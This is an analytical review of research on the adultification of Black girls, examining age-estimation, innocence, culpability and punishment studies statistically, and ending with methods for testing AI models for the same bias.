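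The choice of raters could also explain some of the disagreement. Two thirds of the parents were White, like most of Goff's raters, but only about 5% of the Californian students were. Students from Asian backgrounds gave higher age estimates for children they saw as darker-skinned, while other students showed no significant pattern of this kind. Men overestimated the ages of children older than about nine by more than women did, which may be relevant to policing because most police officers are men. Experience with children seems less important, since students who often spent time with children or lived with them were no more accurate than other students, although only two of the 400 were parents.

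A stranger's estimate of a child's age may also have little to do with how adults treat a child they know. Bridgewater's dissertation found no significant relationship between looking older and grades, disciplinary actions at school, behaviour problems or social skills at age 12. The students who estimated the children's ages had never met them, while the adults who taught and disciplined the children presumably knew how old they were. Police officers and shop guards more often deal with children they don't know. Koch and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which adults tended to overestimate the ages of mature-looking adolescents they did not know.

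The effect of hair and dress on perceived age remains almost untested. The Californian headshots left out most clothing but not hair, and the researchers could not standardize either because they had filmed the children for other purposes. The pilot with edited pictures used identical uniforms and hidden faces. Neither design could show whether adults read braids, beads or dyed hair as grown-up on a Black girl, as the teenager in the photography project described. Testing that would require pictures of the same girl with different hairstyles and clothes.

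A better study of the basic question would have raters judge Black and White girls aged 10 to 17 with known birth dates and similar physical development, both with and without an accusation. It would also need many more faces. Detecting a one-year gap four times out of five would take about 35 girls in each group, and detecting a half-year gap would take about 135, if girls vary in apparent age as much as the 12-year-olds in California did and about 16 people rate each picture.

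## Perceived innocence and need for protection

Researchers also measure adultification by asking adults how much children of a given race and age need protection, or how much they know about sex. The questions include no photograph or description of a child, so the answers are about a group rather than an individual child. The two main surveys are the first study in Goff's 2014 paper, which did not separate girls from boys, and the 2017 Georgetown survey, which used a version of that study's method adapted for girls. Because the questions are only text, researchers can also put them to a language model.

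### Goff's innocence scale

Goff and colleagues ran a pretest to find out which characteristics students associated with innocence, then turned seven of them into questions. The questions covered how much children need protection, how much they need care, how well they can care for themselves, how much of a danger they are to others, how much of a danger they are to themselves, how cute they are, and how innocent they are. High ratings on self-care or danger lowered a group's innocence score.

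In Study 1, 123 students, nearly all of them women and 111 of them White, answered these questions about six age groups. The researchers randomly assigned each student to rate White people, Black people or people of unstated race. The table gives the average scores, on a scale that appears to run from 1 to 7.

| Age group | White | Black | Race not stated | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
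| 0–4 | 6.19 | 6.15 | 6.05 | 0.04 |
| 5–9 | 5.31 | 5.38 | 5.30 | −0.07 |
| 10–13 | 4.50 | 3.31 | 4.39 | 1.19 |
| 14–17 | 3.33 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 0.34 |
| 18–21 | 2.91 | 2.33 | 2.74 | 0.58 |
| 22–25 | 2.77 | 2.03 | 2.61 | 0.74 |

Race made no significant difference up to age nine. At 10–13, Black children scored 3.31, almost the same as White adolescents aged 14–17 (3.33). Students therefore found the two groups about equally innocent on the seven questions combined. This was not a four-year error in judging age, because the questionnaire gave the children's ages.

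Scores fell with age for both white and Black children, but the larger drop came earlier for Black children. White children's scores fell by 0.81 points between the 5–9 and 10–13 groups and by another 1.17 points by 14–17. Over the same two intervals, Black children's scores fell by 2.07 points and then by only 0.32. Students seem to have applied their view of teenagers to Black children at 10–13, one age group early.

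The difference at ages 10–13 is far too large to attribute to chance. The evidence for a difference at ages 14–17 is weaker. If the three groups of students were equal in size, its p-value is about .03 before correcting for multiple comparisons, and it might not be significant after correction. The published overall averages for White and Black targets (3.97 and 3.57) also don't match the averages of the six rows (4.17 and 3.70), perhaps because some students skipped questions.

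Students who read about children of unstated race gave nearly the same ratings as those who read about White children. Either students pictured White children when race was unstated, or they lowered their ratings for Black children without raising them for White children.

The scale's reliability was .65, below the .70 that researchers often want as a minimum. A reliability of 1 would mean that the seven answers rise and fall together perfectly. With seven questions, .65 implies an average correlation of only about .2 between any two of them, so the scale combines rather different judgements. One question may work backwards, because rating a child as a danger to herself lowers her innocence score. A toddler who might fall down the stairs is a danger to herself, but that is a reason to protect her. The paper gives only the combined scores, so a reader cannot tell whether students thought Black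 12-year-olds needed less care or were more dangerous.

The questionnaire used phrases like "Black 10- to 13-year-olds", so students may have pictured mostly boys. *Examining the Consequences of Dehumanization and Adultification* cites a 2008 experiment in which participants mistook the sex of Black women in photographs far more often than that of White women or of men. Study 1 therefore cannot show how adults see either Black girls or Black boys.

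### The Georgetown survey

Epstein and colleagues recruited 325 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 74% were White and 62% were women. The researchers told them only that the questionnaire was about children's development in the 21st century. They randomly assigned each person to answer about either Black girls or White girls.

Five of the nine questions appear to have asked how much the girls seem older than their age, take on adult responsibilities, act independently, know about adult topics, and know about sex. The other four asked how much they need nurturing, protection, support and comfort. Respondents answered separately for girls aged 0–4, 5–9, 10–14 and 15–19, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". The middle option, between "a little" and "somewhat", was "undecided", which is not really an amount.

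Respondents saw Black girls as more adult than White girls in every age bracket from 5–9 to 15–19, with the largest difference at 10–14. There was no statistically significant difference at 0–4, but the questions may work badly at that age, since almost everyone thinks a toddler needs a great deal of protection.

The peak surprised the researchers. Epstein, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Reclaiming Black Girlhood with Hand Games*, had expected two parallel lines and then an increase for Black girls in high school. Part of the later decline may come from the age brackets, because the oldest includes women of 18 and 19, whom respondents can correctly regard as adults. But the peak roughly matches Study 1, where the largest difference was at ages 10–13. Georgetown Law describes the survey as a pilot for a larger investigation.

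### What a latent mean is

Epstein and colleagues did not simply average the answers. They compared latent means, which are averages of a quantity that nobody can observe directly. If people who think girls know a lot about sex also tend to think them independent and in little need of comfort, a statistical model can treat all three answers as signs of one underlying perception. For each question, the model has this form:

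answer = baseline + (weight × adultification) + error

The weight is how strongly the question reflects the shared perception. The error covers everything else that affects a person's answer.

The comparison is fair only if the questions work the same way for people rating Black girls as for people rating White girls, a condition called measurement invariance. Researchers usually test first whether the same questions belong together in both groups, then whether the questions' weights match, and then whether their baselines match.

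The third step matters for questions like the one on adult responsibilities, because beliefs about girls' home lives can raise the answers without any difference in perceived innocence. In an invented example, the baseline is 2.5, the weight is 0.8, and the latent mean is 0 for White girls and 0.3 for Black girls. The model then predicts average answers of 2.5 and 2.74. If the real average for Black girls is 3.2, the shared perception cannot explain the extra 0.46, so the baselines differ between the two groups.

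This check can expose one odd question, but it cannot detect a belief that raises all nine answers together. Epstein and colleagues report that they ran invariance analyses but do not give the results of each step. They also do not give averages for individual questions, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, sexual knowledge contributed more to the result than the need for comfort.

The latent scores have no everyday unit. A score of 0.30 for Black girls would not mean that respondents see them as 30% more adult than White girls, or 0.30 years older. The researchers set White girls' score to zero in every age bracket as a reference point, which doesn't mean that people see a White toddler and a White 17-year-old as equally adult.

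The vertical axis of the survey's chart ends at 0.40, but the report does not state the unit. If the unit is one standard deviation, which is a common choice, a score of 0.40 would put about 66% of the people rating Black girls above the average for those rating White girls, compared with 50% if there were no difference. That would be a moderate effect, and the two groups' ratings would overlap a great deal.

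### What the nine questions capture

Some of the questions fit the idea of innocence better than others. Calling girls independent, for example, can be a compliment. Someone who thinks Black girls face more hardship, such as poverty, may say that they take on more adult responsibilities but also that they need more support, and these answers could push the score in opposite directions.

Some evidence suggests that these perceptions don't form a single attitude. In the second of two surveys in *I Am a Child*, political scientists asked 2,266 adults about stereotypes of Black girls, and the answers formed two clusters. One combined being sexual with being disrespectful, and the other combined maturity with independence. People who scored high on the first cluster were more likely to support harsh school discipline, while the second cluster mostly had no significant relationship with that support.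 The Georgetown score adds independence and sexual knowledge together, so it may hide the difference between an admiring view of Black girls and a hostile one.

Writers have also read too much into the age at which the difference begins. *I Am a Child* states that the Georgetown respondents "viewed Black girls as adults at 5 years old", five years earlier than Black boys. The survey found only that respondents rated Black girls aged 5–9 as more adult than White girls of the same age, and they could have done so while seeing both as small children. The comparison with boys has no basis in these surveys, since Study 1 asked about children in general. Study 1 also asked different questions, none about sex or adult duties, and this alone could explain why its first racial difference appeared at a later age.

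### What Black women and girls report

*Listening to Black Women and Girls* (Blake and Epstein, 2019) reports the results of focus groups that followed the survey. Blake and Epstein asked Black women and girls whether the survey's findings matched their own lives, and almost none said they did not. One participant in her thirties compared the question to being told that researchers had discovered the sky is blue. The participants' agreement is not an independent test of the findings, because they were responding to the survey's conclusions and no White girls took part. Their accounts do show how being seen as needing less protection can affect Black girls.

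One woman remembered the school nurse asking her aunt whether she, then a sixth grader, was sexually active. She was sure the nurse would never have asked that about her White friend. A girl in the 13–17 group said that from about age 13, she heard "you know better" after any mistake and then got the worst punishment possible. Others thought a crying White girl gets more sympathy than a crying Black girl.

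Participants also repeatedly mentioned the real adult duties some girls have. One woman in her twenties said that Black girls in poor families do have to grow up, because of money as well as race. Another participant worked with girls who stayed at home to look after five siblings. This supports the suspicion that answers about responsibility and independence partly reflect how some girls live.

Blake and Epstein argue that such duties feed the bias. When a girl has learned to act maturely, adults have a reason to think she needs no protection, and some mothers teach their daughters to act older because they expect harsh treatment. One educator described colleagues who forget that a girl is 10 because she answered them like an adult. These colleagues correctly notice the girl's mature manner but draw the wrong conclusion about her needs. A survey about girls in general cannot distinguish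 this mistake from a stereotype that adults apply before a girl has spoken.

The *Risk, Adultification, Messaging, and Protection Scale (RAMPS)*, published in January 2026, measures girls' own experience. Its questions were based on interviews with 25 Black girls, refined with 20 others and then answered by 575 Black girls aged 9 to 18, mostly recruited through social media advertisements. Four statements about looking or acting grown make up the adultification score. In the half of the sample used to confirm the scale, average answers ranged from 3.64 to 3.95 out of 5. The four statements had a reliability of .81, noticeably higher than that of Goff's innocence scale.

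The developers also reported the results of all three invariance steps, which suggest that the questions work the same way for girls aged 9–12, 13–15 and 16–18. This allows comparisons between age groups, but not between races, because only Black girls took part. White girls might have an equally high average.

The scale also has a protection score, based on items such as whether a parent has taught the girl to protect her body. Girls who felt more adultified reported slightly more protection, contrary to what one might expect, with a correlation of .15 according to the table. The article's text gives .66, but the table lists that number for a different pair of scores, so it is probably a copying error. Parents may talk more about safety to girls who look grown, or these warnings may make girls more aware of how others see them. RAMPS measures the protection girls receive, mainly from parents,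 while the Georgetown questions measured how much protection strangers think girls need.

Crooks and colleagues found that girls who reported more adultification also reported more sexual risk. They examined girls' relationships with mothers, fathers, friends and community, and only closeness to friends helped explain the link. They conclude that adultification is a bias in perception that also has tangible outcomes. Sexual activity could also lead to adultification, since a girl who is already sexually active may hear more often that she acts grown.

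### Later samples

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the full nine-question survey with teachers or police officers, whose views would matter most. Epstein and colleagues did not ask about occupation, so nobody knows how many of the 325 respondents worked with children.

The two experiments in *I Am a Child* come closest to a replication. They included 1,466 adults in March 2020 and 2,266 in October. Each person read about a student whose shorts broke the school dress code and who had previously worn forbidden tank tops. The student's name was randomly assigned as Keisha, Emily, Jamal or Jake. Respondents then rated how much students like this one act older than their age, are a danger to others and are experienced with sex, using questions from Goff's scale and the Georgetown survey. The table shows the average ratings for the two girls, Keisha and Emily, on a scale that appears to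 run from 0 to 3.

| Perception | Keisha, March | Emily, March | Keisha, October | Emily, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts older than her age | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Danger to others | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Experienced with sex | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

In March, only the difference in perceived danger was significant. The paper reports significant differences on all three questions in October, but the printed averages and standard errors give a p-value of about .03 for acting older and about .2 for danger. The difference in sexual experience is clearer. These results modestly support the Georgetown result. Every average is closer to "not at all" than to the middle of the scale.

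The experiments also differ from the survey in ways that limit the comparison. The case never states the student's age, so one respondent may be judging an imagined 11-year-old and another a 17-year-old. The names may suggest social class as well as race. Respondents also did not rate the need for nurturing, protection, support or comfort, which make up almost half of the Georgetown questionnaire.

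The best evidence about adults who deal with children comes from a survey with a different purpose. *Stereotyping across intersections of race and age* (Priest, Slopen and colleagues, 2018) analysed answers from 1,022 White Americans who worked or volunteered with children. About 52% rated Black adults as prone to violence, and 23% rated Black children aged eight or under the same way. Respondents judged Black teenagers as negatively as Black adults, and more often called the teenagers lazy (41% against 24%). Being very young seems to protect Black children from some of the stereotype, but that protection has gone by the teenage years. The survey did not separate girls from boys, and it skipped ages 9 to 12, when the other two surveys suggest much of the change happens.

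*Examining the Consequences of Dehumanization and Adultification* comes closer than the preceding evidence to showing how an adult sees a particular girl, because each of its 342 participants judged one pictured student, aged 12 to 14, after reading about an altercation with police. In the account, four other students had attacked this student in a restroom and then blamed her or him. Participants rated the physical and emotional harm the student suffered. They generally saw Black girls as less victimized than White girls or Black boys, which is consistent with the belief that Black girls need less comfort and protection. However, the researchers used only one photograph for each combination of race, sex and age, so differences between the faces could account for part of the result.

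### The link to punishment

Epstein and colleagues suggest that seeing Black girls as less innocent contributes to harsher discipline, but say that establishing a causal connection is beyond the scope of their work. According to federal figures for 2015–16 that Blake and Epstein quote, Black girls made up 8% of students and 14% of those suspended from school, while White girls made up 24% of students and 8% of those suspended. Black girls were about five times as likely to be suspended as White girls. The Georgetown respondents did not make these decisions, and the survey did not ask them to punish anyone.

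In the second experiment in *I Am a Child*, respondents supported harsher punishment for Keisha than for Jake. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for whether respondents saw the student as dangerous, acting older, or sexually experienced. Perceived danger had the strongest relationship with punishment. These results are consistent with perceptions driving punishment, but the experimenters varied only the student's name. A respondent who already disliked the student might both call her dangerous and want her suspended. Researchers could test whether perceptions affect punishment by giving people evidence that a girl is harmless or needs protection and seeing whether they punish her less.

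## Perceived culpability

In Goff's experiments, students and police officers rated how culpable, or responsible, each boy was for his alleged crime. They blamed Black boys more than White boys for serious crimes but not for minor ones. There is less evidence about girls, and participants in the most detailed experiment that includes them answered questions about police use of force and injury rather than blame.

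### Goff's culpability scale

After estimating a boy's age, raters in the experiments by Goff and colleagues answered four questions about him on a scale that appears to run from 1 to 7:

- how responsible he is for his own actions
- how much he can care for himself
- how likely he is to persist in the behaviour
- how likely it is that he did not intend the consequences (a high rating here lowers his score)

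The question about persistence reflects one of the Supreme Court's reasons in *Roper*, that a young offender's character is still forming. None of the questions is about pressure from other people, which was another of its reasons.

The question about self-care fits least well. It appears in almost the same words on the innocence scale, and older children can do more for themselves. A rater who thinks a boy is 17 should give him a higher rating than one who thinks he is 13, regardless of what either thinks of his crime. This builds some connection between perceived age and "culpability" into the scale. The paper does not report the four questions separately, so readers cannot check the result without this one.

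The table gives the students' average scores.

| Charge | Black boys | White boys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony | 5.51 | 4.48 | 1.03 |
| Misdemeanour | 5.08 | 4.97 | 0.11 |

The difference for misdemeanours was not statistically significant. A felony charge raised the score for Black boys by 0.43 points and lowered it for White boys by 0.49, so more than half of the change in the gap came from students blaming White boys less. Surprisingly, students held White boys less responsible for crimes like arson or armed carjacking than for crimes like shoplifting, perhaps because a serious crime was so unlike their idea of a White boy that they looked for an excuse. The paper does not describe rotating the crimes among the photographs, so the boys in the felony cases may also have had more innocent faces.

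The printed standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.6 points for the felony gap. They also imply an F statistic of about 16, but the paper reports 85.30. The gap is significant with either value. The officers' age estimates have a similar mismatch. The paper is also inconsistent about Latino boys. According to the results section, students blamed them more than White boys, but according to the discussion, they did not.

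Police officers showed a similar pattern. A felony charge raised the culpability scores they gave Black boys and lowered those they gave White boys, but race made no significant difference for misdemeanours. They blamed Black and Latino felony suspects about equally, and both more than White suspects.

Raters who more readily associated Black people with apes gave Black boys higher culpability scores. The correlations were .51 and .57 among students and .72 and .81 among officers. Like the correlations with age errors, each comes from about 20 people and is very high for such a short test. *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) cites a review that found an average correlation of .24 between such tests and behaviour towards Black and White people. A correlation of .24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in behaviour, while .81 would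 account for 66% of the variation in blame.

### Does looking older lead to more blame?

Raters who overestimated boys' ages by more also gave higher culpability scores. The correlation was .28 among students, .46 among officers and .41 in the later experiment that used animal names as primes. Statistically, age errors account for about 8% of the variation in the students' scores and 21% in the officers'.

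A rater who thinks a boy is 17 may expect more self-control from him and so blame him more. But blame could also affect perceived age, because someone who reads about an armed carjacking may decide that the culprit must be nearly an adult. The jump in age estimates for Black boys accused of felonies suggests this happens. Race could also raise both ratings separately. The correlations combine raters who judged Black boys with raters who judged other boys, so the two ratings would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

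Goff and colleagues acknowledge that perceived age could affect perceived culpability, or the reverse. But they also write that the correlation among officers suggests "the dangers to children of being perceived as older", which assumes that perceived age affects blame.

Even if it does, perceived age would explain little of the racial difference among students. Judging from the printed standard deviations, a correlation of .28 corresponds to roughly 0.1 points of blame for each extra year of perceived age. The students' racial age gap for felonies was 1.96 years, so:

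blame explained by age = 1.96 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2 points

The actual gap in culpability was 1.03 points. The scores for White boys also suggest that something besides perceived age affected culpability, since a felony charge lowered their score by half a point but hardly changed how old they looked.

People might also treat Black children harshly without seeing them as older. *Examining the Consequences of Dehumanization and Adultification* describes Rollo's 2018 objection that Black people have long been associated with childhood, and that childhood has historically meant exposure to violence rather than safety from it. If Rollo is right, correcting adults' mistakes about children's ages would not remove the harsh treatment.

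Researchers could test whether looking older causes more blame by varying a girl's stated age and apparent age independently. For example, a case file about a stolen phone could give the girl's age as 13 or 16 and include a picture edited to make her look 13 or 16. Using Black and White girls makes eight versions, and each participant sees one at random. If participants who read "13" blame the older-looking girl more, her appearance is the cause. If they blame a Black girl more than a White girl with the same stated and apparent age, race affects blame in some way other than by making her look older. The researchers would need pictures of several girls of each race, and they should ask participants how old they believe the girl is, since people don't always accept a stated age.

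Koch's edited pictures and Carter's drawings of girls at different stages of puberty supply parts of this design, though the teachers in Carter's study did not rate blame. Testing the reverse, whether blame affects perceived age, is simpler and only requires rotating the charges among the faces.

### Experiments that bring race to mind

Other researchers have kept the crime constant and varied whether people had race in mind. Graham and Lowery (2004) did this in *Priming Unconscious Racial Stereotypes about Adolescent Offenders*, with police officers in one experiment and juvenile probation officers in another. Each officer saw subliminal flashes of words either related to Black people or unrelated to race. They then read about an adolescent who had allegedly shoplifted from a convenience store or assaulted a peer. The cases didn't state the adolescent's race and left the causes of the crime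 unclear.

Officers who had seen the race-related words judged the adolescent more negatively on traits such as hostility. They also considered the adolescent more culpable and more likely to reoffend, and they favoured harsher punishment. The effect did not depend on their conscious attitudes towards African Americans.

The words included "ghetto", "homeboy" and "dreadlocks" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2008). "Ghetto" also suggests poverty and crime, so some of the effect may come from those associations rather than from race alone. The experiments also rely on subliminal priming, which is a weakness of Goff's Study 4 as well.

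In *Race and the Fragility of the Legal Distinction between Juveniles and Adults*, Rattan, Levine and colleagues (2012) used a visible word to indicate race instead. A nationally representative sample of 735 White Americans read that the Supreme Court was considering whether juveniles could receive life without parole for crimes in which nobody died. The text gave the example of a 14-year-old male with 17 earlier juvenile convictions who had raped an elderly woman. The two versions differed only in whether they called him black or white.

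The analysis included the 658 participants who later remembered the offender's race correctly. On a six-point scale, support for such sentences averaged 4.40 among those who had read about a Black offender and 4.18 among those who had read about a White one. Participants then rated how blameworthy juveniles are for such crimes, from 1 (less blameworthy than adults) to 6 (equally blameworthy). These ratings averaged 4.42 in the Black-offender group and 4.14 in the White-offender group.

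These effects are small. The standardized difference in blame was 0.19, which means about 58% of people who read about a Black offender gave a higher rating than the average among people who read about a White offender, compared with 50% if race made no difference. Both averages are closer to "equally blameworthy" than to "less blameworthy". Even people who read about a White offender mostly did not apply the principle behind *Roper* to a crime this serious.

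Participants rated juveniles in general, so reading about a single Black offender made them stricter towards young offenders as a class. A mistake about the offender's age is unlikely to explain the difference, because both versions gave it as 14. Participants may still have imagined a more grown-up boy when they read that he was Black.

Rattan and colleagues propose that race increases blame, which in turn increases support for the sentence. Their statistical test was consistent with this, but also with support for the sentence increasing blame. The second explanation is quite plausible because participants rated the sentence first. Someone who has just endorsed life imprisonment for juveniles has a reason to say that juveniles are as blameworthy as adults.

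These experiments don't show how race affects sentencing in real courts, because decision-makers can sometimes resist a bias. Rachlinski and colleagues found that trial judges had the same kinds of implicit racial bias as other people and that these biases could influence their judgement, but that judges could compensate when they were motivated enough.

### Girls restrained by a school police officer

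The experiment in *Examining the Consequences of Dehumanization and Adultification* varied both race and sex. Its participants, who came from an online research platform, were 42 years old on average, and 82% were White.

In the first session, participants took a timed test that measured how strongly they associated Black and White adults with animals, objects and human qualities. They pressed the space bar when a face or word fitted a named category and did nothing otherwise. The researchers scored accuracy, so participants who were more accurate when the categories were Black faces and animal words received a higher score for that association. Each participant saw faces of either men or women.

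At least a day later, participants estimated the student's age from a headshot and then read about the restroom attack. After the false accusation, the student charged at the attackers twice. When a school police officer stepped in, the student kicked him in the groin and stomach, and the officer used force again. At the end of the story, the student complained of pain in the face and head.

The table gives the average results. The age errors for all students except Black girls are calculated from the published averages by race and by sex. The other ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

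| Rating | Black girl | White girl | Black boy | White boy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age error in years | 1.64 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| Severity of the force | 3.96 | 4.34 | 4.25 | 4.31 |
| Justification for the force | 3.91 | 3.79 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Physical harm | 3.80 | 4.26 | 4.43 | 4.13 |
| Emotional harm | 4.49 | 4.78 | 4.97 | 4.40 |

Participants overestimated Black girls' ages the most, but largely because they overestimated girls' ages in general. The racial age gap was about 0.3 years for girls and 0.9 years for boys, and the gap for girls could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −0.6 to 1.2 years). The headline result therefore overstates the experiment's evidence that adults see Black girls as older than White girls.

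In the sorting test, participants associated Black women with animals more strongly than they did White women, and Black men more strongly than White men. They also associated Black men with objects more strongly than they did White men, but the corresponding difference for women was not significant. These associations predicted little about how participants judged the police incident. Those who associated Black people more strongly with animals were slightly more likely to see the force as justified (a correlation of .17), but this relationship was no longer significant in the fuller statistical models.

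Race had little effect on whether participants thought the force was justified. The clearest difference between the two girls was in physical harm, which participants rated 0.46 points lower for the Black girl (p = .045). They also rated her emotional harm lower, though not significantly. But they thought the Black boy suffered significantly more emotional harm than the White boy.

The researchers suggest that people have become more sensitive to police violence against Black boys but not against Black girls. This explanation fits the averages, but the experiment did not test it. They had predicted that participants would see girls as more harmed than boys and White students as more harmed than Black students, but they found neither overall difference. They warn that the sample may have been too small to detect combined effects of race and sex reliably. The result with a p-value of .045 came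 from one of several comparisons and needs replication.

One of the main measures is hard to interpret. The researchers measured excessive force by asking participants to rate the officer's force and the student's resistance from 0 to 100, then subtracting resistance from force. The average difference was −12, which they interpreted as slightly too little force. But when participants directly rated whether the force was too little or too much, with 50 meaning appropriate, the average was 63, or somewhat too much.

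Perceived age was a more consistent predictor than dehumanization. For each year participants overestimated the student's age, they rated the force 0.16 points more justified and 0.13 points less severe. They estimated age before reading the story, so the student's behaviour in it cannot have raised the estimate, which avoids one of the problems with Goff's correlations. However, a person who distrusts teenagers might still guess a higher age and side with the officer.

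Perceived age does not explain the racial difference between the girls, however. The 0.3-year gap would raise ratings of how justified the force was by only about 0.05 points. For physical harm, the correlation with perceived age implies that ratings drop by about 0.08 points per year, or 0.02 points for that gap, far less than the 0.46-point difference in participants' ratings.

Nobody asked the participants how responsible the girl was for kicking the officer. A participant could think she was badly hurt and still entirely to blame, so the harm ratings do not measure culpability. The dress-code experiment in *I Am a Child* did not measure blame separately either.

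### Guilt, credibility, danger and punishment

A low culpability rating may reflect doubts about guilt. Suppose police charge a 14-year-old girl with arson on weak evidence. One person gives her a low responsibility rating because he doubts that she lit the fire. Another is sure she did but gives the same rating because of her age. Only the second person's answer reflects perceived culpability. Researchers can separate the two by stating that the girl has confessed, or by first asking whether she lit the fire.

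Adults are sometimes less likely to presume guilt in Black children than in White children. In *Adult's veracity judgments of Black and White children's statements*, Zanette, Hagi Hussein and Malloy (2023) asked 593 Americans, half of them Black and half White, to read about 7-year-olds whom a teacher suspected of cheating on a spelling test or damaging a laptop. Each child denied it. Participants thought the child was lying, and therefore guilty, in 36% of cases when the child was Black and 54% when the child was White. The difference was similar among Black and White participants.

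This may be partly because participants wanted to avoid prejudice. Among White participants, those who cared more about being unprejudiced were less likely to call a Black child a liar. Each participant also judged one Black child and one White child, which made the comparison easier to notice than in Goff's experiments. The children were under ten, the age at which a racial difference in perceived innocence first appeared in Goff's survey. The experiment included girls, but the published results combine them with boys.

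A girl's credibility affects how culpable she seems, even when she certainly did what she is accused of. For example, a girl might admit carrying stolen phones but say that an older boyfriend threatened her. Two people may agree that any girl threatened that way would deserve little blame, but if only one of them believes her, they will give her different culpability ratings.

Adults can also believe a child and still hold her responsible. Zanette and colleagues describe a study in which mostly White British adults convicted an alleged child abuser more often when the child was Black (79%) than White (69%). They also cite 2004 research by Bottoms and colleagues, in which adults tended to see Black victims of abuse as more mature and more responsible for it than White victims. An adult could therefore believe a Black girl who reports abuse but think she should have prevented it.

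How dangerous a child is depends on what she may do next. A girl who sets fires during episodes of psychosis may be very dangerous but hardly to blame. She would still score higher for culpability on Goff's scale because she is likely to do it again. Graham and Lowery avoided this problem by asking about culpability and reoffending separately.

Deserved punishment can depend on luck as well as blame. Suppose two 13-year-old girls throw stones from a bridge equally carelessly. One girl's stone lands in the road, and the other's blinds a driver. Many people would want to punish the second girl more heavily while accepting that she was no more reckless. In the experiment by Rattan and colleagues, ratings of blame and support for life sentences correlated at .64, so the two were closely related but far from interchangeable.

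## What changes when a model takes the test

In the human experiments, researchers chose a photograph or wrote a case, and a person judged it. An AI model can replace the person who judges, the source of the picture or case, or both, and each choice changes what the result measures. Researchers must also decide what counts as a participant, and whether a scale developed for people means anything when a model fills it in.

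### Three arrangements

The tests closest to the human experiments ask the model to judge a girl whose details the researcher has fixed. The researcher can show a vision-language model a photograph of a girl with a known birth date and ask how old she looks, or give a language model the case of the girl with the unpaid lipstick, changing only her name between versions. Any consistent difference in the answers between those versions then comes from the name.

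An image generator makes the pictures, and people judge them. A generated girl has no true age, only a prompted age, the age written in the request. If raters think a picture of a "14-year-old" shows a girl of 17, the generator may have made her look older or the raters may be overestimating. An error that is equal for both races cancels out of the racial age gap, but racial bias among the raters would still distort the gap.

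Castleman and Korolova, who had people rate generated images, acknowledge that their raters may have been biased. They gave the raters descriptive scales to reduce subjectivity, and cite the high agreement between raters as a sign that the scales generally worked. But raters who share a stereotype would also agree. A better check is to have the same people estimate the ages of real girls from photographs. If, for example, the racial gap in their age estimates is 0.4 years for real photographs and 1.5 years for generated images, about 1.1 years can be attributed to the generator, assuming the raters treat both kinds of picture alike.

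In the third arrangement, the model writes the case and then decides it. Castleman and Korolova gave language models two names, such as Erin and Latasha, and asked them to write a profile of each girl and decide which should be suspended and which given detention. They chose this method partly because models refuse to make this choice when asked directly, but will make it once there are profiles to compare.

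In one example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote profiles in which Erin talked back to teachers and Latasha damaged property in a fight, then chose to suspend Latasha. A head teacher who read the profiles without the names might make the same decision, so the racial difference could come entirely from the profiles. A researcher could test this by swapping the names in the finished profiles and asking the model to decide again. If the suspension stays with the profile that describes the fight, the model is responding to conduct, and if it follows Latasha's name, the decision itself is biased.

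| Arrangement | Is the true age known? | Is the offence held fixed? | Whose perception is measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges a photograph or written case | Yes for a photograph with a birth date; a written case can state an age | Yes, if the researcher supplies one | The model's |
| Model makes a picture and people judge it | No, only the prompted age | There is usually no offence | The raters', in response to the model's picture |
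| Model writes a case and decides it | No, the model makes up the age | No, the model makes up the conduct | The model's, of girls it has invented |

A model's "perception" here means only the pattern in its answers. Castleman and Korolova also asked models to rate groups, such as "Black girls", on traits like innocence. Their test is a version of the first arrangement without an individual target, much like the surveys of perceived innocence.

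### Why 50 runs are not 50 participants

Castleman and Korolova asked each model every rating question 50 times for each race. The answers can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. But all 50 come from the same trained model, whereas 50 people bring different experiences and beliefs. A researcher can also change how much the answers vary by adjusting a setting called temperature.

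Repeated runs are a proper sample for a narrow question, such as whether one model rates Black girls higher when asked in one exact wording. A researcher needs many names or faces to generalize to Black and White girls, many wordings to generalize to other ways of asking, and many models to generalize to language models as a whole. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls treating dependent answers as independent pseudoreplication.

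Suppose a model rates how much a girl is to blame for a theft, on a scale from 1 to 7. A researcher runs the case 50 times with each of five Black-sounding and five White-sounding names, which gives 250 ratings per race. The average rating is 0.4 points higher for the Black-sounding names. The standard deviation is 0.5 both for the averages of different names of the same race and for repeated ratings of a single name.

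With names as the units of analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −0.3 to 1.1, so the gap could easily be due to the choice of names. Treating each run as a person narrows the interval to 0.28 to 0.52, which seems to leave no doubt that the gap is real.

The design effect measures how much information the repetition wastes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula:

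design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per name, and ρ is the share of total variation due to differences between names. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and n is 50, so the design effect is 25.5. Dividing 250 by 25.5 gives about 10, so the 250 ratings carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

Increasing the number of runs to 500 per name shrinks the misleading interval to 0.36 to 0.44 but hardly changes the correct one. Spreading the original 250 ratings over 25 names, with ten runs each, would narrow the correct interval to about 0.1 to 0.7. The estimated gap is 0.4 in every version, so the mistake can't be detected from the average. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the same point in its statistical appendix, and notes that counting each answer separately in one of its measurements would have inflated the effective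 sample size more than a hundredfold.

In their decision scenarios, Castleman and Korolova drew on a list of names and randomized their order across 240 prompts, which is sounder than repeating one pair of names. But a name can also affect a model's answer for reasons unrelated to race. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that hiring models that retrieve applicants could be about as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. An adultification test therefore needs a baseline, such as how much the blame changes when one White-sounding name replaces another.

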